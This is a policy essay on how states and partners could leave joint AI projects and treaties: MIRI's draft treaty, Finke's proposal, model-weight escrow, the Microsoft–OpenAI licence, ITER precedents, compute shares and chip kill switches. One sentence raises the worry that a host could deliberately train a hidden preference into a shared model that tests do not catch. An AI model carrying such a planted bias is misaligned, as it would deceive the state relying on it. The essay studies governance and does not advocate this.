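Partners in Project Tapestry would hand over even less. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project in 2026. According to its *Project Tapestry* page, partners keep their own data and chips, train a shared base model by exchanging weights, and can each build and fully own a derivative model.

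Christopher Nguyen, one of Project Tapestry's architects, calls the underlying principle "anti-capture". According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, he wants the technical design, and not just policy, to guarantee that partners don't lose what they rely on because somebody else has changed strategy.

Under this design, a partner that left would keep its data, machines and derivative model but would miss later improvements to the base. The project is still setting up its governance and legal entity and has not yet published departure terms. It will also need a rule for what happens to a leaver's contributions. Participants at the project's planning workshop discussed keeping a history of every partner's updates and rolling back individual ones. A leaver could then ask the project to remove its contribution, or the remaining partners could remove it against the leaver's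 wishes.

The first trial, which finished in September 2026, gives a little evidence on how well partners would cope with a departure. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving any training data. When one site dropped off, the others kept training locally on the latest update available. But merging their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. A partner that leaves stops merging, so its model might fall behind, though the trial did not test this directly.

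The project is also far from the frontier. The AI Alliance plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt frontier scale no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find enough compute, data and capital. Partners can leave easily for now, partly because the project offers little for them to depend on.

### Leaving a treaty that restrains AI

The most detailed exit terms are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Its purpose is to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and moves AI chips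 into monitored facilities. (This is David Abecassis; Adrien Abecassis is the first author of the plan for mid-sized economies.)

Article XV makes the treaty unlimited in duration, but allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording is common in arms control. Since each state judges its own interests, the condition is easier to meet than it looks. The United States used the same formula when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. According to Finke, President Bush publicly explained that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states.

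Scher and colleagues propose that a departing state give 12 months' notice, which is what the Outer Space Treaty requires and longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90 days. They want the longer period because the state would have a lot to do before leaving. It would have to help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.

A state that leaves must, under international supervision, move every covered chip cluster and any equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory and into approved hands, or make them permanently unusable. A covered cluster is anything with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. The state would also lose the ability it had as a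 member to run existing AI models on its chips in monitored facilities. It would therefore be worse off than a member of a joint project that took nothing when it left but still had some chips at home.

A state that leaves could still face what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows members to sabotage its systems, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions. Any action must be proportionate, come with a public explanation, and stop once the threat has gone.

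Members also agree not to treat such an attack on them as aggression. A state that had left would presumably no longer be bound by that promise and might retaliate.

Scher and colleagues say that the withdrawal measures go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. As a precedent for keeping a state exposed to protective actions after it withdraws, they cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sanctions are a precedent for penalising a former member, but a weaker one for letting individual states use force on their own initiative, with a review by the treaty's Executive Council afterwards. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop North Korea, and they suggest tougher optional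 barriers, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

These terms are severe because of a fear that if one state leaves to race for superintelligence, others will follow. A reader on an online forum objected that the terms seemed underdeveloped and politically unrealistic, and doubted that any superpower would give power to a body if it could never take that power back.

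One of the draft's authors replied that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms, had little confidence in these ones and expected states to negotiate heavily over them. But the author thought the objection overlooked the treaty's assumption that at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence and will act to keep AI hardware away from outsiders. A state could join and get chips for running existing models, or stay out and risk having no chips or having members disrupt its AI work. Under those conditions, withdrawal would not look very attractive.

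This explains why a smaller state might stay, but it is less convincing for the United States and China, which would have to do much of the enforcing. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so if the United States gave notice, it could presumably block any plan for removing its own data centres. The reader also asked the author why the two powers would sign before a coalition existed that could put them at a disadvantage for staying out, and the reply about life outside the treaty does not answer that.

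### Four months or twelve

Finke chose four months with a different emergency in mind, in which a state that is outside the treaty and was previously far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a facility to house them.

He assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, so the outsider needs to build only one. He bases his estimate on the fastest completed build, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months to build. He also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. A lower limit on training might also shorten the time, because a smaller data centre could reach it.

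Under MIRI's terms, a member in this position could not leave to compete. It would spend its notice period dismantling its own data centres and have to rely on the coalition to stop the outsider. Finke doesn't assume that members can stop anyone. In his scenario, they cannot shut down each other's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly to deal with the threat of an outside state developing frontier AI, and he would leave it out if no such state had a realistic chance of doing so. He thinks withdrawal clauses have caused trouble elsewhere, citing the disputes over North Korea and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He contrasts these cases with the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and for about 14 years could not be ended by one party's notice. This is thin evidence, since Finke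 notes that several parties broke the naval treaty in spirit or outright before Japan gave notice.

Leaving out the clause would also be less drastic in his plan than in MIRI's, because a state that changed its mind about AI's risks would have to wait but would not be bound indefinitely. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

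The table compares the exit terms of all seven proposals, including what each would imply where it has no explicit rule.

| Proposal | Right to leave | Notice | What a leaver would have | Restrictions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No term | No term | No agreed payout | Limits on its scientists' work and on chip imports |
| Forethought | No term | No term | No agreed payout | Loss of AI trade if it trains a frontier model without permission |
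| Abecassis and colleagues | For founders to decide | For founders to decide | Depends on how the project shares its models | For founders to decide |
| Bostrom | Sale of shares | No term | The sale price | No specific term |
| AI Alliance | No published term | No published term | Its own data, chips and derivative model | No published term |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, after extraordinary events | 12 months | No large chip clusters | Protective actions if it pursues superintelligence |
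| Finke | Yes, after extraordinary events | 4 months | Its existing laboratories and chips | No specific term |

These notice periods do not transfer directly to a joint project. A signatory of Finke's treaty would want a short notice period, because it already has laboratories and is waiting for permission to use them fully. B has closed its programme, so it would want to keep its access to the joint model until it had an alternative. If it needed its own gigawatt-scale data centre, even the fastest planned construction would take all of MIRI's 12-month notice period.

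B might also belong to both kinds of agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored AI project could be one of the conditions for lifting their restrictions. Finke considers a similar condition and assumes that the original limits would still apply to everyone outside the project. If B left the project but remained under those limits, it could not train a frontier model to replace the one it had lost, however much money or time it had. It would depend on models it took with it or bought from others.

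## What could a leaving member do with a copy of the weights?

Model weights are a file, and B could carry a copy home on a few hard drives. Whether it could use the copy depends on what else it has. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced with Microsoft, one of its main investors, is a useful guide to what else B might need, because the two companies had to decide who could use each part of an AI system. Microsoft's rights cover the weights, the architecture (the network's design), the inference code that runs the model, the finetuning code that adapts it, and intellectual property related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft has separate rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop the models, and these rights end sooner.

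### Running, adapting and replacing the model

To run the model, B needs the weights, the architecture, the inference code, chips, and a few engineers who know the system. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips would barely hold the model and 16 would leave some memory for the computation. The 16 chips would cost about $500,000, which almost any government could afford.

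Running the model for a whole civil service would cost much more. If one set of 16 chips could serve 200 people at once (an invented figure, since the real one varies widely with the task), 100,000 officials working at the same time would need 500 sets, or 8,000 chips. Those would cost about $250 million, not counting power and buildings. A state that had shipped its chips to A's site would first have to get them back or buy more.

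To adapt the model, B also needs the finetuning code, examples of the behaviour it wants, and people who can test the result. Adapting the model takes far less compute than the original training.

Building a successor is much harder, because B would need the training data, the training code, the project's research methods and a leading cluster of its own. The copy could help by writing code and running experiments, but the remaining members would be using newer models for the same work. A copy would therefore let B keep using the model it helped to build, but would not make B a frontier developer.

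### How quickly a copy loses value

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them about tenfold in a year.

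B's copy would stay as capable as it was on the day B left. But it would improve B's outside option only to the extent that it beats the best open model, which B could download anyway. The best open models are Chinese, so Finke's estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by around seven months is a rough guide to how far open models trail American ones.

The table assumes that the joint model is at the frontier when B leaves and has a time horizon of 24 hours. It also assumes that both trends continue and that B does not improve its copy.

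| Months after B leaves | Newest frontier model | Best open model | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 | 52 hours | 13 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 | 92 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 12 | 242 hours | 63 hours | 24 hours |

B starts with a model that can handle tasks four times as long as the best open model can. After seven months that advantage is gone, and after a year B would do better to download an open model.

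B's advantage may last less than seven months, because a project among mid-sized economies might trail the frontier. If it trailed by four months, the advantage would last only three. If it trailed by more than seven, the copy would give B no capability it could not get for free. But Chinese developers could stop publishing their weights, in which case B's copy would stay ahead for much longer.

The loss also depends on what B uses the model for. When a better model appears elsewhere, a ministry that uses B's copy to translate documents loses nothing, but a cybersecurity agency is worse off because its attackers may have the better model. B might also prefer an older model that it helped train over a newer one whose training it could not inspect.

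Because the lead is short, the treaty should state which day's model B receives. Under the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months' notice, a copy made on the day B gave notice would be a year old when B left, and five months behind the open models. A copy made on B's last day would have the full seven-month lead. A will probably want the earlier date, to avoid training new models for a partner that has said it is leaving.

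### Five forms of weights term

A treaty could give B something less than the current weights, or put conditions on when it receives them.

| Form | What B has after leaving | Main risk to B |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The current weights and the code to run them | A refuses to hand them over |
| Older version | The weights from an agreed earlier date | Open models have already caught up |
| Copy in escrow | A copy that others must release | The holders refuse, or the copy is out of date |
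| Licence to run | Permission to use the model on its own machines or on A's | A cuts off the service or disputes the licence |
| Right to train on outputs | A smaller model of its own | The smaller model fails at harder tasks |

Letting B take an older version of the weights would allow A to keep its newest work, but it would give B only a small lead over open models. Those models are seven months behind, so a six-month-old version would put B one month ahead of them. Few versions would be both old enough for A to give up willingly and new enough to be useful to B.

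A licence to run the model gives B a customer's access if the model stays on A's machines, and A can switch that access off. If B runs the weights on its own machines, the licence is close to a full copy with rules attached, such as that B may use the model in public services but may not sell it.

The right to train on outputs would let B ask the joint model many questions and train a smaller model on the answers, which developers call distillation. AI companies usually forbid customers to build competing models this way, so B would need the right in writing. B would also have to collect the answers before it lost access, which gives it another reason to want a long notice period. The smaller model would need less compute to run, and A could not take it back. It seems to suit a state with few chips better than a full copy would, although B would still need enough compute to train it.

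### Retraining the copy

A copy of the weights has the same alignment target as the project's model. If B left because A had won a vote to put A's law first, the model B took would also put A's law first.

B could retrain the model if it had the finetuning code and a good set of examples. It would be easier to start from the base model, the version before developers train it to follow a particular set of values. B could also ask for the last version from before the disputed vote, which might be only a few weeks old. A clause letting the leaver choose among recent versions would be little trouble for A and could save B a lot of work.

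B would find it harder to check that the retraining had worked. The model might follow B's law in every test and still favour A in some situation that nobody had tested. If relations were bad enough, B might also suspect that A had deliberately trained in a hidden preference.

Other members might object to any retraining. Forethought's draft treaty calls for constraints that keep the AI from being loyal to any single country, and it counts a model as secure only if nobody could realistically alter it into an unsafe one. A member with a full copy could try to make the model loyal to one country, unsafe, or both. Founders who adopted that draft and then added a term letting leaving members take the weights would have to weaken either the draft's requirements or the new term.

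### Who holds the key?

Even a well-drafted right to the weights is of little use if A can refuse to hand them over. Escrow is meant to prevent this by leaving a copy with a third party. For example, companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have an agent hold its source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt.

An agent that held the whole copy could steal it, lose it or give in to pressure. Threshold key sharing avoids relying on one holder by splitting the key among several, so that a set number of them can rebuild it together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method in 1979. When any two holders are enough to rebuild the key, each holder gets a different point on a straight line, and any two points determine the line, which gives the key.

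Suppose the key is 7. The members pick another number at random, say 3, and use the line y = 7 + 3x. A receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. B receives its height at x = 2, which is 13, and a neutral agent receives its height at x = 3, which is 16. If B and the agent combine their parts, they can see that the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back two steps from B's 13 brings them to 7, which is the key. B alone has a single point, and lines through a single point can lead back to any key at all. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one part reveals nothing.)

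With these three holders, A cannot block a release that the agent supports, and B cannot take the model without the agent or A. B should still keep the encrypted file on its own territory, because a key is useless if A has the only copy of the file. A would also have to deposit each new model as the project finished it. If A stopped doing so for seven months, the copy in escrow would be no better than an open model. The agent should check from time to time that the file is current and that it opens.

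In Forethought's plan, six of the nine founding members would have to combine their parts. The line becomes a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine, so a founder that leaves with only its own part has nothing it can use.

Under the plan, releasing the weights takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, as host, could block it. But the lock depends on how many founders take part, not on how many votes they hold. Any six of the other eight founders could combine their parts and open the model, even though the treaty forbids it. If B were one of those eight, it would need five of the other seven to help.

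By the same arithmetic, the United States and five allies could decrypt the model and take it, leaving B and two others with three useless parts. The lock would stop the United States from seizing the project by itself, as Forethought intended, but it would give little protection to a member that has fallen out with most of the others.

If four founders left with their parts, the remaining five could not unlock their own model. The project would have to issue new parts each time somebody left. The old parts would still open any old encrypted file that someone had kept, so four leavers would need only two insiders to help them get an out-of-date copy.

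Forethought would encrypt the weights only if this proves technically feasible. One difficulty is that chips have to work on decrypted weights to run the model at a useful speed, and whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them then. Encryption therefore protects a stored copy better than a model in daily use. If A could copy the running model, it would not need the key, and the encryption would keep out only B.

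An escrow agent would have to be outside A's legal reach as well as its territory. An agent with American owners, staff or suppliers might have to obey an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. A neutral state or an international organisation would be safer. Even then, A could put pressure on the agent's government, and B probably wouldn't know how well the agent would resist until B tried to leave.

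### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

The nearest working example of a weights term is Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. When Microsoft invested, it was in a position much like B's. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the investment in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to GeekWire, he called it a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Microsoft was taking on a "massive dependency", so he wanted access to whatever the partnership produced. In a 2022 email he had worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM, which had once relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computers' software.

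Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three rounds between 2019 and 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026), Microsoft received know-how, a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits and the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company (Waters, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*, 2026).

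OpenAI's board unintentionally tested the arrangement on 17 November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The same day, Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, assured customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need". By the next day he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for OpenAI's staff. Late on 19 November he announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues. Hundreds of employees said they would follow, and the board took Altman back five days after firing him.

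Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, written during the crisis, described Microsoft's licence as perpetual and as covering source code and weights for everything short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft also had the computers. It might have lacked people who could use the licence, but the job offers seemed likely to bring them in.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, later testified that those offers "changed the calculus" for the board, because they made the employees' threat to leave more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Another director, Ilya Sutskever, said he had changed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Neither is reported as mentioning the licence, but it is reasonable to infer that it played a part, because employees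 could more easily threaten to move to an employer that already had the models they worked on.

Microsoft stayed in the partnership and did not set up a rival OpenAI. After the crisis, it still had influence over who joined the new board, although Nadella said the board could have ignored his suggestions. He has also made a much stronger claim about Microsoft's independence, which Windows Central used as a headline: *Microsoft CEO says "It wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow"*.

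A leaving state would find it harder to get the people than the weights. Most of the project's researchers might be A's citizens, and A could stop them from moving. B could at least ask for the right to keep its own engineers on the teams that train and run the model, as Microsoft did. British scientists brought knowledge home from Los Alamos this way.

### From milestones to dates

The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra. Luciano-Adams reports that the 2023 deal had already extended Microsoft's access to AGI, but OpenAI's October 2025 announcement presents this as a new term. Such a limit is dangerous for the licensee, since its rights end when the technology becomes most valuable. It also gives power to whoever decides that AGI has arrived.

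The October 2025 agreement dealt with both problems. It required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, with safety guardrails. Its rights to research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI counts models meant only for internal use or research as part of that research. This matters because a developer's strongest model may be unreleased. If B's treaty promised "the project's deployed models", A could keep the best one inside the laboratory and use it to build the next without owing B a copy.

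The same agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, compute thresholds would apply, set well above the scale of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. A joint project could use a similar rule to let a departing member run and adapt its copy of the weights while limiting how far the member could build on them.

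On 27 April 2026 the two companies revised the terms again (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress. Previously, the payments depended on when the panel verified AGI. For B, too, a calendar date would be safer than a milestone that A could declare, delay or dispute.

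However, an end date needs explaining. Rights "through 2032" could mean that Microsoft receives no new models after that year, or that it must stop using the old ones. A member planning to leave would need to know which is meant, because only the first would let it keep using its copy after the date.

Microsoft has put the licence to use. In Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, Nadella says the company has a royalty-free frontier model that it fully plans to exploit. On the same April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it was building on OpenAI's technology to improve its products and lower their costs, and gave examples from its Copilot assistant.

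But Microsoft has also built its own models. *微软CEO深度访谈* (卜), a Chinese report on Nadella's June 2026 interview, describes a family of models that Microsoft trained from scratch to have full control over them. Few companies are better placed to exploit somebody else's weights, and Microsoft still did not want to depend on them. B would have far fewer chips and engineers. It would probably also stop receiving new models on the day it left, whereas Microsoft still receives them because its partnership has continued.

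### What ITER's members keep

States have handled the same problem in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The project's seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which hosts it. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out the withdrawal terms.

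No member could give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first ten years. The host may never withdraw, which guards against the danger that A might leave and keep the site. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so the wait is between one and two years. A member that leaves must still pay its full share of the construction costs, and if it leaves after the reactor starts operating, it must also pay its share of the dismantling costs.

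Leaving was much easier before the agreement came into force. Until then, the signatories applied it provisionally, and any of them could drop out on 120 days' notice. An AI project could likewise make exit easy until members close their own programmes, and set stricter terms afterwards. It could hardly adopt the ten years, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first published less than ten years ago.

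A member leaving ITER is treated more generously under the annex on intellectual property than under the payment terms. The organisation owns what it develops, but it must give every member an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use the results for fusion research. It must also offer members commercial licences on terms at least as good as those for outsiders. All licences already granted continue after a member withdraws (Article 9.2).

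A departed member must also keep licensing its contributions to the others. It seems to have no claim to anything they develop after it leaves, because the organisation's duty to license is to its members.

In a joint AI project, these terms would let B keep using every model that existed when it left, free for research and at a fair price for business. A would keep the right to use B's techniques. An ITER member can use its licence because it already has the relevant documents and has built some of the parts itself, but B could do little with its licence if the weights had never left A's data centre.

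ITER's protection is also weaker for trade secrets that members bring with them. The organisation gets a firm licence to the secrets it needs to build and run the reactor, but the other members get only a promise of best efforts to license or supply them on commercial terms. This is a serious gap for AI, where so much expertise is secret. A could hand over the weights but withhold the methods it had before the project began, including some that B needed to retrain the model.

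Article 20 of the ITER agreement exempts members from transferring material, equipment or technology if their export-control laws forbid it. B should refuse a similar exception in an AI project, or at least narrow it. Under such an exception, A could put model weights on its control list the week after B gave notice, and would then have no duty to deliver them.

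## Can a member take its share of the compute?

Even if A hands over the weights, B needs chips to run them, and B shipped its own chips to A's site when it joined. The members could therefore agree that B leaves with a share of the project's compute, which they could define in several ways.

B might get chips in its own territory. The project would build one of its data centres in B, and if B left, it would disconnect the site and keep using it. B might instead get reserved hours, a fixed fraction of the time on A's cluster, which A's engineers would keep running for B after it left. Or B might get a right to buy future chips, with a guaranteed place in the manufacturer's queue and perhaps an agreed price.

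A tenth of the hours on 100,000 chips gives B as much computation as 10,000 chips in its own territory. But A can cut off B's access to the shared chips by closing an account, while it would have great trouble getting chips back from B's territory.

### Location, ownership and control

A data centre can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and operated by engineers in a third. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) treats ownership separately from location. It suggests that foreign-owned machines on European soil might give Europe enough leverage to negotiate for access to frontier models, but that fully securing sensitive data may require a high degree of European control.

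B needs that control to keep working after a quarrel. If A's national cloud company owned and ran the site in B, B's police could occupy the building, but the company would still have the passwords. B would also lack control if it owned chips in A's building. It would remain the legal owner after withdrawing, but it would need A to open the doors and probably to grant an export licence.

Abecassis and colleagues advise their proposed partnership to minimise its use of compute that is in non-member states or belongs to foreign entities. They say it could rent compute at first, but that renting creates substantial vulnerabilities over time. Their advice is about outsiders, but A becomes an outsider to B on the day B leaves, so B should apply the same advice to A's compute.

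A host could block both reserved hours and purchase rights by requiring licences. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology. A could use a law like that to cut off B's hours. As The Future Society notes, the department can already control access to advanced chips through deals with particular countries and individual licences, so a right to buy from American manufacturers depends on getting a licence. Forethought suggests that the United States might also obtain a guarantee that suppliers will sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the joint project, which would be a further obstacle to buying them.

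Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the other eight founders divided their half equally, each would host about 6% of the total, more than three times its average equity stake. A founder that kept the machines on its soil would leave with more than it had paid for. The draft treaty doesn't give it that right, however, or settle who owns the machines. (Britain and Euratom had to sort out a similar question about nuclear material after Brexit.)

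### What a tenth of a cluster can do

The compute used to run a model is easy to divide. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and answers its own users, so a tenth of the chips can serve about a tenth of the users. Training is harder to divide because all the chips work on a single model and have to keep exchanging results. With a tenth of the chips, training the same model takes about ten times as long, and by then it may not be worth having.

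A joint AI project can involve a very large amount of compute. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it announced in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips in a post that appears in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

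Analysts usually compare such clusters in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines these by a chip's theoretical rate of 8-bit operations, relative to that of Nvidia's older H100. A Grace Blackwell chip's rate is about 2.5 times as high, so Astra's cluster was equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s.

That is more than most countries have. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000, and the rest of the G7 had 79,000. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimated that the United States had about 1.4 million at the beginning of 2026 and Europe had about 123,000.

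The table shows how long each stock of chips would take to repeat Astra's training run, assuming that the original run took three months, that the chips do nothing else, and that training speed is proportional to the number of chips. Three months is close to the 90 to 100 days that leaked data suggest for GPT-4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat the run |
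|---|---|---|
| Astra's whole cluster | 250,000 | 3 months |
| Nine-tenths of it | 225,000 | 3.3 months |
| All of Europe, early 2026 | 123,000 | 6 months |
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | 9.5 months |
| A tenth of Astra's cluster | 25,000 | 30 months |

If B took a tenth of such a cluster, A's next run would take ten days longer, while B would need two and a half years for the same run. The loss would hardly weaken A's bargaining position. B's share would be enough to provide a good service for its ministries, but not to sustain a frontier programme.

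B could still train a model. By Transformer's figures, a tenth of Astra's cluster has about three times the computing power of the 25,000 older chips used to train GPT-4. B could therefore repeat that run in about a month, though GPT-4 came out in 2023.

B would even do better to delay a large run than to start it at once. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If B waits w months before it starts, the total time to match Astra is

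w + 30 / 3^(w/12)

which is lowest when w is about 11. B would then train for another 11 months and finish after 22, instead of the 30 it would need if it began immediately. This assumes that B learns the new methods as they appear, and many of them would be A's secrets. Epoch AI uses a similar model to estimate the longest training run worth doing, and includes cheaper chips and growing budgets, which give a developer further reasons to wait.

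B would also need some of its chips for other work. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to running models for users. If B set aside the same share, the 30 months would become about 54.

The national figures are probably too low. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025, and Abecassis and colleagues drew on Epoch's data for their national shares. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of a single family of chips, Google's TPUs, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's figure for the whole United States at the start of the year. A fuller count would shorten the times for Europe and the G7, but B's tenth would still need 30 months.

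A fixed number of chips also falls behind quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a tenth of today's largest cluster will equal less than 1% of the largest cluster in two years. This is the best argument for a right to buy future chips, especially if the treaty defines it as a share of what the project buys each year rather than a fixed number. B would have to pay for the chips and would need a data centre with enough power to run them.

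### Pooling chips that stay at home

The members could avoid some of these problems by never moving the chips to A. Distributed training lets data centres in different places train a model together. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele report that the techniques have matured rapidly since 2023, and they examine whether Europe could use them to build frontier models.

They find that distributed training would make electricity much easier to get. Utilities are more willing to promise power to several smaller sites than to one enormous one, and the sites can queue for power in different countries at the same time. It would also make agreement easier, because more countries would get a data centre. It would not add any chips, but without it Europe's chips would remain scattered among clusters too small for frontier work. Counting confirmed and likely projects, they expect Europe to have about 3.2 million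 H100-equivalents by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

A member thinking about exit benefits from keeping its chips at home throughout. If B hosted and ran a tenth of the project's machines, it could leave by disconnecting them, and A could not withhold the hardware. But B's cluster would then be too small on its own, so B would need new partners, and the same techniques would help it join them. Four departing members with a tenth each could together repeat the Astra run in seven and a half months.

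The arrangement has drawbacks. Long-distance links are slower than the wiring inside a building, so distant sites must either wait for each other or exchange results less often. Exchanging results less often made the model worse in Project Tapestry's trial. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend a survey of Europe's cross-border fibre, and they want the EU to clarify how data-protection and sovereignty rules apply to training traffic between its members. States without a common legal system would have to agree on such rules from scratch in their treaty.

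Even American developers may have to spread their largest clusters across several sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of this size are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centres across regions. If that becomes normal, A will find it harder to argue that efficiency requires keeping every chip on its soil.

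Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that spreading the chips also makes a project harder to shut down. B would welcome this if it feared that A might cut it off. The other members would like it less if B left and began training something dangerous, and some proposals would let them stop B's chips remotely.

### Kill switches, chip licences and third-country sites

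Forethought proposes fitting the project's data centres with kill switches and giving the leaders of all the founding members access to them. The switches are meant to protect the smaller founders against defection by the United States, the host, for instance if it took full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI.

They would also improve B's bargaining position in an ordinary dispute, if B could use its switch alone. In the earlier example of a long dispute, A got 40 and B got 10 until they settled on 65 and 35. If B could stop the whole project, both would get nothing during the dispute, and they would settle on 50 each. A might not believe B's threat to use the switch, since B would lose its own 10 by doing so.

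When B leaves, the remaining founders could still switch off the data centre in B, and B could still switch off theirs. The treaty would need to require both sides to give up their switches on the day of departure. Each side would then have to confirm that the other had kept no hidden means of access, which could take longer than the notice period.

Scher and colleagues describe a harsher version, optional kill switches that would make the shutdown permanent. The switches would protect the United States and China from each other if either left to race for superintelligence. They are one of three barriers that Scher and colleagues suggest but don't adopt, in addition to their rule that a member that leaves must remove or disable its clusters.

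Another of their options is a chip that needs renewed approval to keep working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains a simple form of it, called offline licensing. Each licence lets the chip perform a set number of operations, after which it stops until its owner supplies a new licence. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a licence for 5 × 10²¹ operations would last about a month at full speed. The licence can arrive on physical media, so the chip doesn't have to be online. The system fails if somebody can forge licences.

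The other members would have to act to use a kill switch against B, and they may hesitate, but a licence lapses if they do nothing. In Scher and colleagues' version, several parties must approve each renewal, so the remaining members can disable a departing member's chips by withholding approval. B's ministries would lose the models they already ran as well as any new training, because both draw on the same budget.

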